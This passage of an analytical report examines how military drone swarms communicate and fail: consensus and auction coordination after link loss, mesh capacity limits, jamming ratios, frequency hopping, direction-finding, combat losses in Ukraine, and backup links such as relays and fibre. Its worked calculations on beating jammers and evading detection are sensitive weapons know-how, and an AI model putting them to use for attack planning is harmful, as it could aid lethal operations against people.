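Suppose an enemy shoots down the third drone in the line of six. The first two can still exchange messages, and so can the last three, but no messages pass between the two groups. λ₂ is now 0, and the five survivors can never all agree, however long they run. If the loss comes before the averaging starts, the pair settles on 5 m for the enemy vehicle's position and the other three on 40 m. Each drone's value then matches its neighbours' values, so the drones cannot detect the split from the values alone.

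The auction fails in a similar way. If there are five targets and both groups rank them alike, the pair takes the best two and the other group takes the best three. Two targets then get two drones each, and two get none. The proof assumes a network that joins all the drones, so here it guarantees a conflict-free assignment only within each group.

A timeout shows that some drones have gone silent, but not why. They may have been destroyed, or may be behind a hill and still flying to their targets. If the software reassigns those targets, two drones may attack the same one, but if it waits, a target may escape. Planners can reduce these risks by giving each part of the swarm its own area before take-off, but the swarm then loses some of the flexibility that was the reason for linking the drones.

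Other patterns are less affected by the same loss. A ring of six becomes a line of five, with a λ₂ of 0.38, so the remaining drones still reach agreement, but more slowly. A fully connected group is barely affected. The original line would stay connected if it lost a drone at either end instead.

A temporary break does much less harm. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proved in 2003 that a group can still align its values when links come and go. The drones never all have to be connected at once, as long as the links that appear during each successive period together join the whole group. Olfati-Saber and colleagues add that the final value then depends on the order in which links appear, so nobody can predict it exactly. An auction can also recover if the separated groups regain contact and compare bids before any drone drops a bomb. The first premise of the satellite argument, that swarms need communication,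 therefore doesn't imply that they need it constantly. A link that works for one second in every ten may be enough to divide fixed targets among the drones, but not to hold a tight formation.

### Why a growing mesh slows down

Adding drones to a mesh network increases its total capacity but reduces each drone's share. Gupta and Kumar (2000) showed this in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks* for n identical radios in a fixed area, each sending data to a destination some distance away.

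There are two causes. Most messages need several hops, so each radio spends much of its time relaying other radios' traffic. Radios near a receiver also have to stay silent while it is receiving, or their signals would interfere with the incoming one. Doubling the transmission range halves the number of hops but quadruples the area in which other radios have to stay silent, so the best range is the shortest one that still keeps the whole network connected.

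Even with ideal positions and perfect scheduling, the capacity per radio falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of radios. Going from 10 drones to 100 would cut each drone's share to about a third. Gupta and Kumar found a slightly steeper fall, 1/√(n log n), for randomly placed radios, but Franceschetti, Dousse and colleagues later showed in *On the throughput capacity of random wireless networks* that randomly placed radios can also achieve 1/√n. Dividing the channel into several smaller ones does not change these limits. Adding drones that only relay data helps very little. By Gupta and Kumar's formula, a network of 100 randomly placed radios would need almost 4,500 relays to increase the capacity of each original radio fivefold.

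The limit applies to ordinary relaying, in which each radio receives a message and sends it on. Özgür, Lévêque and Tse (2007) showed that if neighbouring radios transmit together as one large antenna, total capacity can in theory grow almost in proportion to the number of radios. An ordinary mesh does not provide the close cooperation this requires.

This limit affects some coordination methods more than others. Gupta and Kumar note that radios that communicate only with near neighbours can keep a constant data rate however large the network becomes. Flocking and consensus need only this local communication. An auction also uses only local messages, but the bid lists that drones exchange grow with the number of targets.

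Sharing everything with every drone takes much more network capacity. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Serhii Kupriienko, the head of Swarmer, defines a swarm as a group with no leader in which every member knows everything about all the others. If each drone sends 50 bytes five times a second, and every drone repeats every message once so that it reaches the whole group, traffic grows with the square of the number of drones. Three drones produce 18 kbit/s, eight produce 128 kbit/s, 25 produce 1.25 Mbit/s and 100 produce 20 Mbit/s. Without the repeats, 100 drones would produce only 0.2 Mbit/s, but each drone would have to be within direct range of all the others.

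Drone Swarm Orchestrator's *Literature Review* (2026), written to guide a software project, estimates that one shared 250 kbit/s radio can support at most 10 to 15 drones sending full status reports ten times a second. This is a developer's rule of thumb, not a measurement. The review recommends sending less data, prioritizing positions and urgent warnings over routine data, and using two radios, with a slow long-range one for commands and a Wi-Fi mesh for bulky data.

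### Field trials and combat use

Public evidence of how these methods work in the air is thin, and much of it comes from the organisations that built the swarms. The Pentagon said the 103 drones in the 2016 Perdix trial made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation. OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities, ended with a field experiment in Tennessee in November 2021. Raytheon BBN, which developed one of the swarms, said a single operator had controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. These results show that large groups can fly together in a prepared trial, but the figures don't include how many messages were lost or how the drones would have coped with jamming.

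Combat groups are far smaller. The officer who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said his unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). The first combat use, about a year earlier, was mine-laying, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*. Mine-laying was a sensible first use because the places to be mined do not move and a late message does little harm. Strikes on soldiers, equipment and infrastructure followed.

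Swarmer's own figures are much larger. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians at the front had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software, and the company later reported 100,000 combat missions. It would take 700 units like the officer's to reach even the lower figure, so most of the operations probably did not involve a group. Swarmer gave the higher figure in early 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public or had just done so, and therefore had a reason to count generously. The officer's count is a better guide to how often drones divide up work, although he is anonymous and speaks mainly for one unit. Ukraine's Arms Monitor notes that published accounts differ on whether such missions are tests, isolated cases or regular use.

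The groups do not seem to have grown much. In September 2025, Swarmer said it had tested 25 drones together and would soon try 100. In August 2026, Militarnyi's essay on swarms still described groups of three, eight or "even twenty-five" drones and called their combat use tactical.

The clearest account of a communication failure in these missions is the officer's description of a network overload. Firstpost attributes the overload to early versions of Swarmer's software. Position data alone probably didn't cause it, because eight drones produce only 128 kbit/s even when they repeat all of one another's messages. Either the drones were also exchanging bulkier data, such as images or maps, or the radios were very slow. Published accounts of the missions seldom name the radios, so it is hard to tell which. Failures in US Navy trials with uncrewed boats are better documented, but those boats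 relied on satellite links.

Ukraine's group-controlled cargo drones, by contrast, all connect to a single control interface, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The network as described is a star with the operator's station at the centre. The ministry also says that the system doubled one battalion's deliveries within a month. If accurate, that increase shows how much pilot time the software saves, but it is little evidence about links between drones, which the ministry does not mention.

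Three drones that can all reach one another directly by radio form about the easiest network to keep connected. If one link fails, the third drone can pass messages between the other two, and if one drone is lost, the remaining two still have a direct link. Long chains are slow to reach agreement and large meshes lose capacity as they grow, but these problems hardly matter with only three drones. Combat experience with groups of three is therefore weak evidence that the same software would keep 100 drones coordinated, especially over broken ground where most of them could not reach each other directly.

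## How jamming breaks a link, and which links survive it

A radio receiver picks up every signal on its channel, so a jammer's success depends on how strong its interference is there compared with the wanted signal. When every path is clear and all the antennas are equal, each signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. The ratio of jamming to signal is then

J/S = (jammer power / transmitter power) × (transmitter distance / jammer distance)²

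Suppose a drone is 10 km from its operator's 1 W control station and 20 km from a 100 W jammer. The jammer has 100 times the power, but doubling the distance cuts the received power by a factor of four, so the interference is 25 times stronger than the operator's signal (14 dB). Another drone in the swarm, transmitting 1 W from 200 m away, is 100 times closer than the jammer. Its signal arrives 100 times stronger than the interference (20 dB).

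A jammer can therefore cut a swarm off from its operators while the drones can still communicate with one another. The drones could keep avoiding collisions and dividing up targets they had already found, but no new orders would reach them. The jammer would also interfere with video sent back to the operators. Even if it is on the far side of the drone, 30 km from the operator, its interference at the ground station is 11 times stronger than the video signal from a drone transmitting at 1 W.

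Warrington's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022) uses "parity distance" for the longest link on which the signal is at least as strong as the jamming. With the powers above, it is a tenth of the receiver's distance from the jammer, or 2 km for a receiver 20 km away. This is only a rough guide, because receivers differ in how much interference they tolerate. An example in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* assumes a missile guidance link that still works when the signal is 6% as strong as the jamming. In the scenario above, a control link with that tolerance would reach about 8.7 km from the operator towards the jammer, compared with 2.7 km at parity.

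### Distance, spacing and terrain

The swarm's advantage shrinks as the drones approach the jammer. The table assumes that the drones fly straight from the operator to a 100 W jammer 30 km away, and that every other transmitter emits 1 W. A ratio above 1 means the jamming is stronger than the signal.

| Distance to jammer | J/S, operator's signal | J/S, neighbour at 200 m | J/S, neighbour at 1 km |
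|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 25 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 10 km | 400 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 5 km | 2,500 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 1 km | 84,000 | 4 | 100 |

Drones 1 km apart receive the jammer and each other at equal strength when they are 10 km from the jammer, while drones 200 m apart reach that point at 2 km. Small jammers can have the same effect at close range. Molloy's interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian practitioners and experts, reported in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, describe "trench jammers" that protect single positions and other jammers mounted on vehicles. A 10 W jammer 500 m from a drone would slightly overpower a neighbour 200 m away. A swarm attacking a defended position is therefore likely to lose some of its internal links in the last few hundred metres, even if they worked until then.

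Flying closer together strengthens these links but makes the group easier to hit. A hundred drones in a square grid with 200 m between neighbours cover an area only 1.8 km across.

The ratio also differs from one receiver to the next, so the drone nearest the jammer may receive nothing while the drones behind it still receive its messages. Such a one-way link can be worse than a complete break for the averaging method in the previous section, because a drone that transmits but cannot receive skews the group's average just as one with a stuck sensor does.

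Terrain can help either side. If the hill that weakened a 2.4 GHz signal by 33 dB in an earlier example stood between the jammer and the drone, the operator's signal would be 80 times stronger than the interference. If it stood between the operator and the drone, the interference would be 50,000 times stronger than the signal. Climbing from 100 m to 800 m gives a drone a clearer path to its operator, but it also lets jammers on 10 m masts reach the drone from 130 km away instead of 54 km.

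Close to the ground, reflections make signals fade with roughly the fourth power of distance, which favours short links even more. In Warrington's example, two 5 W radios with antennas 1.5 m high are 3 km apart, and an 8 W jammer with an antenna 3 m high is 4 km from one of them. At that radio, the jamming is twice as strong as the signal, and the two radios would have to be within 2.5 km of each other for the signal to match it. Moving the jammer 1 km closer cuts that distance to 1.9 km. By the formula, the jammer's extra antenna height helps it more than its extra power does.

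### Frequency hopping and spread spectrum

A jammer has limited power, which it can concentrate on one channel or spread over many. According to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack*, covering ten times the bandwidth leaves about a tenth of the power in the channel the link is using. Frequency-hopping radios exploit this by switching channels many times a second in a sequence that only they know, so the enemy must either guess the channel or jam the whole band. SINCGARS, a US military radio, hops 111 times a second.

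Frequency hopping protects commands better than video. *Survey on Intentional Interference Techniques of GNSS Signals and Radio Links* (Dułowicz, Skokowski and Kelner) gives typical widths of 2 MHz for a control signal and 9 MHz for video. The 2.4 GHz band is 83.5 MHz wide, which fits about 40 control channels but only nine video channels. A jammer that covers the whole band is therefore about 40 times weaker in each control channel than if it jammed that channel alone, and about nine times weaker in each video channel. In the example with 25-to-1 jamming, the 40-fold reduction would make the command signal stronger than the jamming.

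Some drones do not hop their video between frequencies. *LEMMO* (2026), which describes an AI model for analysing radio signals, includes a recording of a drone whose control link hopped across 54 MHz in bursts of about 2.2 milliseconds while its video stayed at one frequency. Under jamming, the pilot of such a drone could lose the picture but keep control.

An enemy can also jam part of the band, sweep across it or try to follow the hops. *Ultra-CAN* (2026) models an eight-channel scheme in which jamming a quarter of the band hits 25% of the hops and a blind sweep hits about 12%. Radios can survive losses of that size by spreading each message over several hops with some redundancy, which lowers the data rate.

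A jammer that follows the hops must first detect each one. In the example, the operator's signal travels 30 km to the jammer and the interference another 20 km to the drone, while the direct signal travels only 10 km. The extra 40 km delays the interference by 0.13 milliseconds. At the fastest rate in *Ultra-CAN*, 100,000 hops a second, the radios have changed channel long before the interference arrives, however fast the jammer reacts. At 111 hops a second, the delay protects only about 1.5% of each hop, so slow hopping works against this kind of jammer only if the jammer is slow to react.

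Direct-sequence spread spectrum sends the signal over a fixed channel much wider than the message needs. The transmitter combines the message with a fast code that looks random, and the receiver uses the same code to compress the message back into a narrow band. This step also spreads out the jamming, so the receiver can filter most of it away. Spreading 20 kbit/s of drone positions over 2 MHz improves the ratio of signal to jamming by a factor of about 100. With jamming 25 times stronger than the signal, the decoded message would be four times stronger than the remaining interference. A 5 Mbit/s video stream would need a 500 MHz channel for the same protection, which is wider than the whole 2.4 GHz band.

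Spread spectrum also has a drawback in swarms. If several drones transmit on the same wide channel at once, the signal from a neighbour 200 m away is 100 times stronger than the signal from a drone 2 km away and can drown it out. The drones have to take turns or adjust their power. Dułowicz and colleagues add that sweeping jammers, which may be too slow to catch hopping radios, work well against direct-sequence signals, which stay on one channel. Designers can combine hopping with direct sequence.

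In Ukraine, drone makers have also moved to other bands. Molloy reports that the main control frequencies were 868 and 915 MHz in 2023, and that by 2025 they ranged from 300–400 MHz up to 1,200 MHz. A jammer covering that whole range would have to spread its power over about 900 MHz instead of a few tens of MHz. Molloy found that jammers along the front still left gaps in this range. However, the lower bands need longer antennas; a quarter-wave antenna for 350 MHz is 21 cm long.

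Better radios cost more and take longer to develop. In *Jam Wars* (Tuddenham, 2026), Kyle Woo of the drone maker Zone 5 Technologies says that military data links are far more expensive than the Wi-Fi chips in consumer drones. Manufacturers also have to test each new component with the rest of the system. Woo has a commercial interest because his company sells military drones, but the price gap helps explain why many cheap drones have gone without these defences.

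### Directional antennas, relays and short transmissions

A ground antenna that makes the signal 25 times stronger in the drone's direction would restore parity in the example. A jammer can use a directional antenna too, but the crew must know where to point it. A directional antenna on the drone also helps reception. When the drone flies towards the enemy, its operator is behind it and the jammer is often ahead, so an antenna facing backwards picks up less of the jamming.

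Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones adopt focused antennas to slip by Russian detection* describes such antennas in use by June 2026 on Vampire bombers and Baton attack drones. A motorized mount keeps each antenna pointed at a relay. This adds weight, and the link drops if the antenna points the wrong way. On the ground, someone may have to aim the antenna. Euromaidan Press also reported on an interceptor crew whose antenna, on top of the bunker, was operated by a soldier who had to aim it more precisely as the drone flew farther away.

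A narrow beam is less useful between drones, since a drone's neighbours may be on every side. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) instead proposes an antenna that blocks signals from the jammer's direction, though this also weakens signals from any neighbour in that direction. An antenna with four elements can block at most three directions. The elements are usually half a wavelength apart, which is 6 cm at 2.4 GHz but 43 cm at 350 MHz, so this defence is harder to fit on a small drone at lower frequencies.

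According to the same paper, one broken link can lead to a loss of communication across the whole network. This is mainly a danger for chains, as the line of six drones in the previous section showed. In *Anti-Jamming based on Beam-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025), software chooses the formation, antenna directions and message routes together. However, the best positions for radio may not be the best for searching or attacking.

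Relays shorten each hop. In the example, four relays between the operator and the drone would keep every hop at parity or better, because each hop could then be a tenth of the receiver's distance from the jammer. But losing any one relay would break this chain of six radios. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review of research on mixed swarms, favours using high-flying drones with long endurance as relays, which it considers more robust than a network of equals. That may be true when paths are blocked, but a high relay is also in view of more jammers.

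Short transmissions give the enemy less time to notice and follow a signal. A 50-byte message takes 0.4 milliseconds at 1 Mbit/s, so a drone that sends five a second is silent 99.8% of the time. A drone sending live video has to transmit almost continuously. Spread spectrum resists jamming by sending data more slowly, which makes each transmission longer. At 20 kbit/s the same five messages would take up 10% of the time, so a designer has to decide whether jamming or detection is the greater danger.

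### How transmitting reveals a position

An enemy can locate a transmitter without decoding its signal. A direction-finder calculates the signal's bearing by comparing how it arrives at several antennas. Two direction-finders some distance apart give bearings that cross at the transmitter. At 10 km, an error of one degree shifts the line by about 175 m, which is close enough for a reconnaissance drone to find the transmitter by camera. Other systems compare the times at which the signal reaches three or more receivers.

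A drone is detectable mainly by the video it sends, and its operator by the commands they send. UNITED24 Media's *With this Ukrainian tech you can spy on Russian drones* describes Chuika, a Ukrainian detector that scans three frequency ranges between 900 and 6,000 MHz and shows up to three sources at once. Chuika and a similar device, Tsukorok, are passive receivers, so they do not expose the soldier carrying them. One of Molloy's interviewees said that anything that transmits at the front line "lights up" and gets hit, which makes ordinary radar unusable there.

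The Russian and Ukrainian armies both hunt drone crews because pilots are harder to replace than drones. Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) reports that the Russian unit Rubikon has made hunting pilots its mission. Detecting radio signals is only one way to find crews. After Russian forces lost access to Starlink in February 2026, they set up Wi-Fi antennas that must stand in the open because they need a clear line of sight. A Ukrainian sergeant quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s Starlink replacement is giving away its positions* says his unit spots these antennas and then looks for the pilots or jammers near them.

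Vehicles can also reveal their positions by transmitting. In November 2025, when fog limited cameras to about 50 yards, Ukrainian drone crews located Russian vehicles by their radio traffic, according to Trench Art's *Fog Blinded Ukraine's Drones* (2025).

Directional antennas make a transmitter harder to detect because they send little of the signal outside the direction they point. A Russian military blogger quoted by Euromaidan Press complained that existing detectors give no warning of Ukrainian drones that carry these antennas. Jammers are easier to detect because they transmit at high power. Over a clear path, an enemy can detect a 100 W transmitter from ten times as far away as a 1 W one. An interviewee told Molloy that crews often send one drone to destroy the jamming station before the others follow.

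A swarm whose drones constantly share all their data by radio is easy to detect. Drones can instead track each other with cameras, as the V2U appears to do, which produces no radio signal to detect. The 2026 review of mixed swarms notes that such drones are also immune to jamming of their internal links but coordinate less efficiently.

### Losses to jamming in Ukraine

The most useful public figures come from a single team. Jajcay kept records during six months as a volunteer in Donbas in 2024 and 2025, and published the results in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). His team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones whose pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. Enemy jamming caused 31% of sorties to fail. Ukrainian jamming that the team hadn't been told about caused about 3% to fail, and interference from other drones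 at least another 3%. The drone hit its target and exploded in 43% of sorties, so enemy jamming caused just over half of the failures.

These are a participant's own records rather than an army's claims, but they cover only one team in one of the most heavily contested sectors. They understate the effect of jamming because they leave out missions the team called off when it knew an area was jammed. But commanders sometimes raised the losses by ordering flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly working. The drones also used unencrypted analogue radio, with up to a dozen teams sharing a few frequencies, and frequency hopping was still rare. A swarm with better radios would probably lose fewer drones to the same jammers.

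Army units publish much larger counts. In January 2026, a Ukrainian brigade said it had suppressed more than 4,500 drones in a year and was now stopping 50 to 70 a day, according to ArmyInform's *More than 4,500 drones ‘grounded’ in a year* (2026). The yearly figure averages about 12 a day, so either the pace had risen about fivefold or the brigade counted differently. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* reports that another unit claimed that total in summer 2026, including 646 FPVs. Both units benefit from reporting high numbers, and a drone that crashes near a jammer may have failed for another reason. Without the number of drones flown, the counts are also little help in estimating the chance that any one drone gets through.

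Higher percentages often refer to different weapons. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* is about Shahed-type drones, most of which have relied on satellite navigation rather than a pilot's video link. Its figure is therefore weak evidence of how well control links or links between drones survive jamming.

A drone's programming determines what it does after a link fails. Some drones fly on, and others return to the last place where they had a stable signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer says his unit exploits the second response by switching its jamming on and off, which keeps a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. If every drone in a swarm follows this rule, a jammer could turn the whole group back without breaking any links between the drones. The officer also showed maps on which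 Russian drones began to avoid his position after the jammer arrived. Such detours use up range but do not appear in any count of losses.

Jamming also disrupts the side that uses it. Jajcay reports that Ukrainian jammers kept his own team from taking off for hours at a time, and that Russian jamming grounded Russian drones too. This gives each side a reason to switch its jammers off from time to time, and a swarm that needs its operators only occasionally could receive new orders during those breaks.

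By September 2026, 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard were controlled through optical fibre instead of radio, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). Jamming is probably a major reason for the change, although fibre also works where terrain blocks radio. In October 2025, the Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian brigade's observation that Russian units near Kharkiv still relied largely on radio-controlled FPVs because they lacked trained operators for fibre-optic ones.

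## Why backup links often fail together

Armed forces prepare for lost links by drawing up a ranked list of a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency link. US forces call this a PACE plan, after the initials. The primary is the best link for normal work, and the alternate does nearly the same job. The contingency link is slower or more awkward, and the emergency link may carry only a few agreed code words. For a group of drones, the order might be a satellite link, a mesh radio, a mobile-phone modem and shortwave.

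The plan also has to specify when to switch. If a drone moves to the alternate after 30 seconds of silence, its operators must move too, or the two sides will be listening on different links. One-way failures complicate this because, when jamming drowns out the commands but not the video, the operators still have a picture on a link that the drone has already left.

A PACE plan ranks links by how well they work. It can still contain four links that all stop for the same reason.

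### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose that three links each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%. Now add a single event that disables all three, such as a strike on the operators' post, and suppose that it happens 5% of the time. The chance of losing everything becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%, some 50 times the earlier figure. Engineers call this common-cause failure: one event disables several links thought to be independent. Adding a fourth link that depends on the same post would only lower the figure to 5.0%. Halving the chance of the strike would lower it to 2.6%.

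Even a small overlap in the causes of failure makes links much more likely to fail together. If each of three links fails 10% of the time, and one failure in ten comes from a cause common to all three, they fail together about 1.1% of the time, about eleven times as often as if their failures were independent.

Testing links one at a time does not show whether they will fail together. Three links that each work 90% of the time might never all fail at once, or might do so as much as 10% of the time, and their individual test results would be the same in both cases. A better test is to disable one thing they might all need, such as satellite navigation, and count how many links still work.

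### A second radio band

The cheapest backup is another radio on a different band. An analyst from Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, told Gosselin-Malo for *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (2025) that some FPV drones carry two or three receivers on separate frequencies. The receivers' antennas also differ in polarization, the direction in which a radio wave's electric field oscillates. An antenna picks up less interference when its polarization is a poor match for the jammer's.

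A backup radio on a band close to the main radio's has a similar range and data rate, up to about 30 km and several megabits a second. Extra receivers on the drone protect only the commands. Backing up the video requires a second transmitter on the drone and a second receiver on the ground. A hill tends to block both bands unless one is much lower than the other.

According to the analyst, many Russian jammers now cover almost the whole spectrum, but crews and power are too scarce to run them day and night. Each side tends to identify who is flying before it switches its jammers on. The first drone may therefore arrive before the jamming starts and the next one after, which favours a group that arrives together over drones that arrive one by one.

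### Relay drones and the Shahed mesh

A relay drone receives a signal and sends it on, usually from a height with a clear view of both ends. According to Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026), which summarizes work by a Kyiv research centre, Russia's mesh radios can now keep Geran drones in contact 150 to 175 km from the farthest ground station. That is about twice the distance documented in 2025. Much of the gain comes from new towers near the front line and along the borders, including in Belarus. Poor video quality and delay now limit the range, but delay matters little to Russia because it mostly uses these drones against fixed targets such as railways and fuel depots.

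The horizon formula gives a 30 m tower a range of about 64 km to a drone flying at 100 m. Each further drone at that height extends the link by up to 82 km, so a 175 km link needs at least two relays. A Geran at 1,000 m would be in the tower's line of sight from 150 km away without a relay, but it would also be in view of enemy radar.

Relaying lowers the data rate. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, explains in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine needs to build its own high-speed Mesh tech* that mesh modems typically have a single transceiver. A relay using one channel must alternate between receiving and sending, which halves the rate. With two relays, all three hops have to take turns, because each relay also picks up its neighbours' transmissions. A 15 Mbit/s radio would then deliver 5 Mbit/s, enough for one high-definition video stream. Beskrestnov wants Ukraine to have stable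 HD video links over 300 to 400 km, which would take three to five relays flying at 100 m.

If each relay has a 90% chance of surviving the mission, a chain of two works 81% of the time and a chain of five only 59%. Adding a separate second chain of five would raise the chance that at least one works to 83%, if the losses are independent. They may not be, because interceptor crews who find one chain will probably search for the other, and both may start from the same tower.

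*Simulation of Attacks on UAV Swarm with Repeater* (2025) models an attacker flooding a network that connects five drones to the ground through a repeater and an airborne base station. At the heaviest load, 10 Mbit/s, the network loses almost 30% of its packets. The paper treats a loss of 2 to 5% as enough to disrupt coordination. That seems too strict, since the averaging and auction methods described earlier tolerate intermittent links, and sending each message three times would cut a random 30% loss to under 3%. The simulated attacker also sends its traffic over the drones' own network, which good encryption should make difficult. The paper's warning that losing the repeater could disorganize the whole swarm is more convincing, although the simulation doesn't test it.

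A network needs fewer relays if they fly much higher. Alexey Chadaev, who heads the Russian drone maker Ushkuynik, has proposed using cheap blimps in the stratosphere, beyond the reach of air defences, according to CEPA's *Musk Throttles Russia's Battlefield Communications*. From 20 km up, the radio horizon to a drone at 100 m is more than 600 km. But the blimps could still be shot down, since a US fighter hit a Chinese balloon at nearly that height in 2023. A single blimp would also be a single point of failure for every drone that used it.

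### Mobile-phone networks

A drone with a modem and a SIM card can use the same masts as a phone. Each mast usually covers a few kilometres, or more in open country, but the network connects the masts by cable or radio, so the operator can be anywhere. A good 4G (LTE) connection carries several megabits a second, enough for compressed video.

The owner of a mobile network can cut a drone's connection to it without a jammer. According to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026), Russia fitted Lancet and Geran-2 attack drones with modems and Ukrainian SIM cards. Ukraine responded by searching mobile traffic for SIM cards moving at high speed and disabling them. A drone could escape notice by flying slowly enough to pass for a car, but it would then be easier to shoot down.

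Coverage also limits mobile links. Masts near the front are often damaged or without mains power, and their backup batteries last only hours. A Ukrainian drone over occupied territory would have to use a Russian-controlled network. Mobile links are therefore more useful for defence and for flights behind friendly lines than for attacks behind enemy lines.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it and exchanges video and commands with its pilot as pulses of light. Glass fibre loses about 0.2 dB per kilometre, or 20 dB over 100 km, while a 2.4 GHz radio signal loses 140 dB over the same distance in open air. The cable routinely carries a gigabit per second.

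Ranges vary with the size of the drone:

- The F5, a small Ukrainian drone for assault squads, carries 1 kg and flies 6 km on fibre, by the maker's figures in Mukhina (2026), *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*.
- Two heavy Ukrainian models have a stated range of up to 25 km, according to 24 Канал's *Нові FPV-дрони "Української бронетехніки" дістають ворона на відстані до 25 кілометрів* (2026).
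- In July 2026, Russia was testing a winged drone similar to its Molniya, with a planned range of 50 km and a warhead of up to 10 kg, as Beskrestnov said in InternetUA's *Ворог випробовує новий дрон-"невидимку" на оптоволокні* (2026).

By 19 November, Russian units were flying more fibre-controlled Molniya drones in several areas, at about 50 m, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

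Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* that a Chinese company already offers longer cable in Russia, on reels of 70, 80 and 100 km, and that the longest costs about $4,500. He notes that a bigger reel makes the drone heavier, which can reduce its speed, agility and payload. Ordinary fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 65 g per kilometre, so 100 km weighs about 6.5 kg without the reel. That would take up most of the weight allowed for the winged drone's warhead.

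The cable can snag on a tree or break under a vehicle, and soldiers sometimes follow it back to the pilot. It also suits swarms poorly, because drones that change places in flight can tangle their cables. Software on the ground could pass messages between the drones, but the group would then be a star network that depends entirely on the operators' post.

### Shortwave and lasers

Shortwave radio can carry brief orders far beyond the horizon by reflecting off the ionosphere, but a distant jammer's signal can reach the receiver the same way. Shortwave's large antennas and the changing ionosphere also limit its use on small drones.

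Laser links offer far higher data rates than radio, but only where nothing blocks the beam. The Hoover Institution note points out that a laser beam is much narrower than a radio signal, so an enemy has trouble intercepting or jamming it. Some drones already carry laser pods for links to the ground, but links between drones are at an early stage, partly because the beam is hard to aim. A beam that spreads by a thousandth of a radian is only 1 m wide after 1 km, and a drone that tilts by a tenth of a degree moves the spot by 1.7 m at that distance. The aiming system has to correct for every gust and vibration.

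The note proposes a cheaper arrangement in which one expensive drone controls many cheap ones, each with a simple optical receiver. The cheap drones could not confirm that an order had arrived, and the group would stop receiving commands if the expensive drone went down.

Fog also stops lasers. In fog that limits visibility to 50 m, light loses about 340 dB per kilometre, or 68 dB over a 200 m link. The V2U's camera tracking would fail in the same fog, so a laser is a poor backup for a camera. It is a good backup for a radio if the threat is jamming.

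| Backup | Typical reach | Data rate | Does a hill block it? | Can a radio jammer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second radio band | Up to about 30 km near the ground | Several Mbit/s | Usually | Yes, if it covers both bands |
| Relay drones | 150–175 km reported | Several Mbit/s, less with each hop | Less often | Yes |
| Mobile-phone network | Wherever masts work | Several Mbit/s | Sometimes | Yes |
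| Fibre-optic cable | 6–50 km, with 100 km reels on sale | About 1 Gbit/s | No | No |
| Shortwave | Hundreds of km or more | A few kbit/s | No | Yes |
| Laser | A few km between small drones | Up to several Gbit/s | Yes | No |

### What the backups have in common

Fibre and radio links share weaknesses that the table leaves out, although it makes fibre look like the natural backup for any of the radios. The most obvious is that the links can all depend on the same operators' post. A crew may keep a mesh radio, a mobile modem and a fibre reel in one dugout, where a single strike would cut all three links. Moving the antennas away from the crew helps only if there are also backup computers and operators elsewhere.

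Backup links can also share a dependence on satellite navigation, which is harder to notice because it carries no messages. Directional antennas and lasers can use it to aim. Frequency-hopping radios often get their time from GPS, as do many mobile networks. Lawfare reports that false GPS signals in Iran degraded Starlink because its terminals use their location to aim their antennas.

When GPS time is lost, two radios in contact can stay synchronized by correcting their clocks from each other's signals, but an idle backup radio has no signal to correct its clock. An ordinary quartz clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts 3.6 milliseconds an hour, so two radios drifting in opposite directions would be 7.2 milliseconds apart after an hour. At 111 hops a second, each hop lasts 9 milliseconds, and the two radios would be on the same channel only about a fifth of the time. The backup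 could therefore fail when the crew first tries it. Better clocks, or a brief exchange between the radios every few minutes, would prevent this.

All the radios on a drone also draw on one battery. A drone that detours around a jammer or raises its transmitting power uses energy that the backup link would need. On the ground, a power cut can disable the phone masts and leave the crew's radios running on a generator.

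Common parts create a similar risk across a whole army. The Typhoon analyst says many pilots and engineers use the same Chinese spare parts. According to an investigation cited by CEPA, one American company, Ubiquiti, made about 80% of the radio-bridge equipment at Russian combat positions. An enemy that found a flaw in one such product, or a way to jam it, could disrupt thousands of links. Russia also gets both mesh modems and fibre from China, and Ukrainian drones have struck Russia's only fibre plant, so a change in Chinese export policy could weaken both backups, even though they use different technology.

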